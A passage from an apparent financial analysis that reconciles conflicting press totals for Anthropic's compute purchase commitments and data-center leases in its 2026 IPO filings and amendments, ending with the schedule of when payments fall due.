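The leases are harder to match to known deals. They begin between 2026 and 2028, and under American accounting rules a company records a lease as a liability only when the lease begins. Anthropic could therefore have signed leases worth $321.4 billion while recording far less than that on its balance sheet. Global Data Center Hub compares Anthropic to a store chain that signs a lease before the mall is built, so that the developer can use the lease to get a construction loan from a bank.

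Broadcom accounts for $161.2 billion, about half of the lease total. The remaining $160 billion can't include the TeraWulf and Riot leases, which date from July and August. It should include rent for the five Fluidstack buildings, which would be about $34 billion over ten years or $69 billion over twenty at the rate Anthropic pays in Kentucky.

That leaves roughly $90 billion to $125 billion of leases with no obvious supplier in the tally. Some may be cloud contracts, since a contract for specific machines that only one customer uses can count as a lease, whatever the companies call it. Others may be deals that Anthropic never announced.

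Anthropic kept the TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 out of the table because its cost isn't settled. According to Zinner, the payments depend on prices, how much capacity arrives and whether certain deployment conditions are met. Google is one of the suppliers, but a commitment with this many conditions is hard to compare with Google's $121.3 billion minimum in Sean's account of the later amendment, although Anthropic describes both as agreed purchases.

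### Why one filing gave the press so many totals

Anthropic left its own total blank in October, with an empty space after the words "more than $". Reporters had to build totals themselves, and they chose different parts:

| Press total | What it probably adds up |
|---|---|
| $475 billion | Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX at $389.9 billion, plus about $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | A $417 billion item, plus the TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 |
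| Up to $750 billion | The $475 billion, plus $125.2 billion for Broadcom's largest lease and up to $150 billion for the later TPUs |
| $800 billion | Either the main suppliers with all of Broadcom's leases, or the sums in the filing's notes |

Fortune published three of these totals on the same day. Kahn's article gives the $475 billion and $750 billion figures. Forlini's gives the range up to $567 billion. That range excludes most of the separate supplier contracts, unless the $417 billion item includes them.

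Kahn calls the $389.9 billion a minimum, but that total includes a maximum of $120.5 billion for SpaceX. The "at least" in the Reuters story has the same problem. The October amounts for the other three suppliers are $114.5 billion, $110 billion and $44.9 billion, which add up to a minimum of $269.4 billion.

The $800 billion figure comes from the headline of Downing's (2026) Tom's Hardware article, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Two sums come close to it. Adding all of Broadcom's leases, AMD and the top of the TPU estimate to the $475 billion gives about $807 billion. The purchase commitments, leases and later obligations total $832 billion.

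Global Data Center Hub warns against the second method because the filing's measures overlap. For example, a contract that Anthropic amended in August could appear in both the June commitments and the later additions. A reporter can't remove the overlap without seeing each contract. The first method is also flawed because it adds minimums, a maximum and an estimate as if they were the same kind of number.

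None of the press totals is a correction of another. Much of the increase from $518 billion in September to $800 billion in October came from including leases and TPUs that Reuters had left out of its list, so the difference doesn't mean that Anthropic committed almost $300 billion more in a month.

### The $417 billion that Fortune dated to December 2025

Forlini wrote that Anthropic signed a $417 billion compute deal with various providers on 31 December 2025, but that date is almost certainly wrong. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic had $54.6 billion in purchase commitments at the end of 2025 and about $50.2 billion in leases that had not yet begun. The total, about $104.8 billion, is a quarter of the deal Forlini described.

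The year-end amounts also fit the deals that Anthropic had announced by then. The leases are close to the $50 billion for Fluidstack. The purchase commitments would cover the $30 billion for Microsoft and leave about $25 billion, which is plausible for the October deal for "tens of billions of dollars" of TPUs. These matches may be partly coincidence, but the year-end amounts are too small to include another $417 billion.

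The likely explanation is a misread accounting note. Companies close their books on 31 December and list important contracts signed after that date in a note on later events. Anthropic's commitments and leases grew by $482 billion in the first half of 2026, so it could easily have listed $417 billion of new contracts in such a note. Forlini says they run for one to 20 years and start in 2026 and 2027, which fits a group of contracts better than a single deal.

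Judging by the announcements from Google, Broadcom and Amazon, Anthropic made most of the commitments in the tally in the spring and summer of 2026. Anyone who checked the tally against $417 billion of deals wrongly dated to December 2025 would conclude that most of it was old commitments that the press found out about late.

### The total Anthropic finally gave

On 2 November, in its first amendment, Anthropic filled in the amount it had left blank for purchase commitments and leases, giving a total of approximately $895.4 billion. Nearly all of it is for compute and infrastructure, and it covers contracts in force on 30 September and those signed since. In the same week, Google's minimum rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

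The next amendment, on 10 November, raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is about 1.7 times the tally.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total is in commitments that either side can end or that depend on a supplier getting financing, buildings or approvals. Excluding these leaves about $682 billion, which is still $165 billion more than the tally. So the tally was too low even by this strict standard, although The Information had presented its dollar figure as a maximum.

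The total also seems to include only a small part of the SpaceX contract. Of the $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after 30 September in that version, Cape Fear Advisors assign about $45.8 billion to long-term commitments and $4.3 billion to the conditional ones, which leaves $19.7 billion. A full year of the SpaceX contract would cost at least $33 billion, but $19.7 billion fits the cost of the months that neither side can cancel. If Anthropic counted only those months, it could pay SpaceX about $100 billion more than the total includes.

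Anthropic may also have left out the TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, as it did in its table. Adding the estimated $125 billion to $150 billion would bring the total above $1 trillion.

### New deals and wider counting

The November total is $384 billion higher than the tally. Anthropic did sign and enlarge deals in the meantime:

| Supplier | In the tally, or before it | Later amount |
|---|---|---|
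| SpaceX | Up to $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Microsoft | $30 billion | At least $44.9 billion |
| Rum Group | None | $13.7 billion |
| Akamai | $1.8 billion | A deal for $11.6 billion |

The Rum Group deal appears in Wallstreetcn's headlines for 14 September. The Akamai deal is for work that runs on general-purpose processors, according to the trade site DCD's *Akamai signs $11.6bn compute deal with Anthropic*. It therefore adds little to Anthropic's supply of AI chips. If the Akamai deal is in addition to the $1.8 billion deal from May, the four changes total about $116 billion.

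That is the most these four deals can explain. The SpaceX deal accounts for $75.5 billion of it. Anthropic may have agreed to some of the increase before 6 September without the reporters knowing. If the November total includes only the firm part of the SpaceX contract, the other three deals add just $40 billion.

Rum Group may also account for the $530 billion figure that The Information used in October, because adding its $13.7 billion to the September tally gives $530.7 billion. If the reporters calculated it this way, they had not yet updated the SpaceX price. That update alone would have raised the total well above $550 billion.

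Neither total should include deals still under negotiation. DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* describes one that would double Nscale's contract. Wallstreetcn's headlines also mention talks, probably those with Stream Data Centers, about leasing up to 1 gigawatt of data center space, with an investment of at least $40 billion.

Roughly another $118 billion comes from counting known deals more broadly. Google and Broadcom come to $282.5 billion with the November minimum, compared with $200 billion in the tally. AMD adds $20 billion, Amazon $10 billion, and Nscale and Lambda up to $6 billion. These differences don't necessarily mean Anthropic bought more from these suppliers after September, because it had the contracts, while the reporters relied on announcements and sources.

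About $150 billion of the difference remains, or $250 billion if Anthropic counted only the firm part of the SpaceX deal. The full 20 years of rent for buildings probably accounts for some of it, especially if The Information's reporters counted only ten years. Leases that Anthropic never announced may account for more of it. Anthropic had signed about $160 billion of leases with companies other than Broadcom by the end of June, more than two months before the tally, so it had probably committed much of the remaining money before the reporters began counting.

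The obligations from after 30 June support the same conclusion. If Anthropic counted them at full price, the deals with TeraWulf, Riot, Volta, AMD, Nscale and Lambda account for about $144 billion of the $245 billion, and all six were public before the tally. That would leave only about $100 billion for newer deals and any that the reporters had missed over the summer.

### When the payments are due

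Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the remaining $449.3 billion between 2031 and 2045.

The prospectus implies that Anthropic will pay an average of $106 billion a year through 2030, about twice the tally's ten-year average of $52 billion. Payments then fall to about $30 billion a year for the next 15 years, partly because most chip and cloud contracts will have ended, leaving mainly long leases for buildings and power. Anthropic will presumably need new chips in those buildings, and it hasn't committed to buying most of them yet.

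The $70.7 billion due in the first year is slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion ($17 billion for the quarter) and 1.8 times its annualized spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter. Sean reports that Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could pay the first year's bill even if its revenue stopped growing. Payments then average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, and Anthropic's ability to make them depends on growth.

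Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this problem in December 2025, before most of the contracts existed. He said the company must order capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in, and that ordering too little would send customers to competitors. He also said Anthropic plans for a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand falls short.
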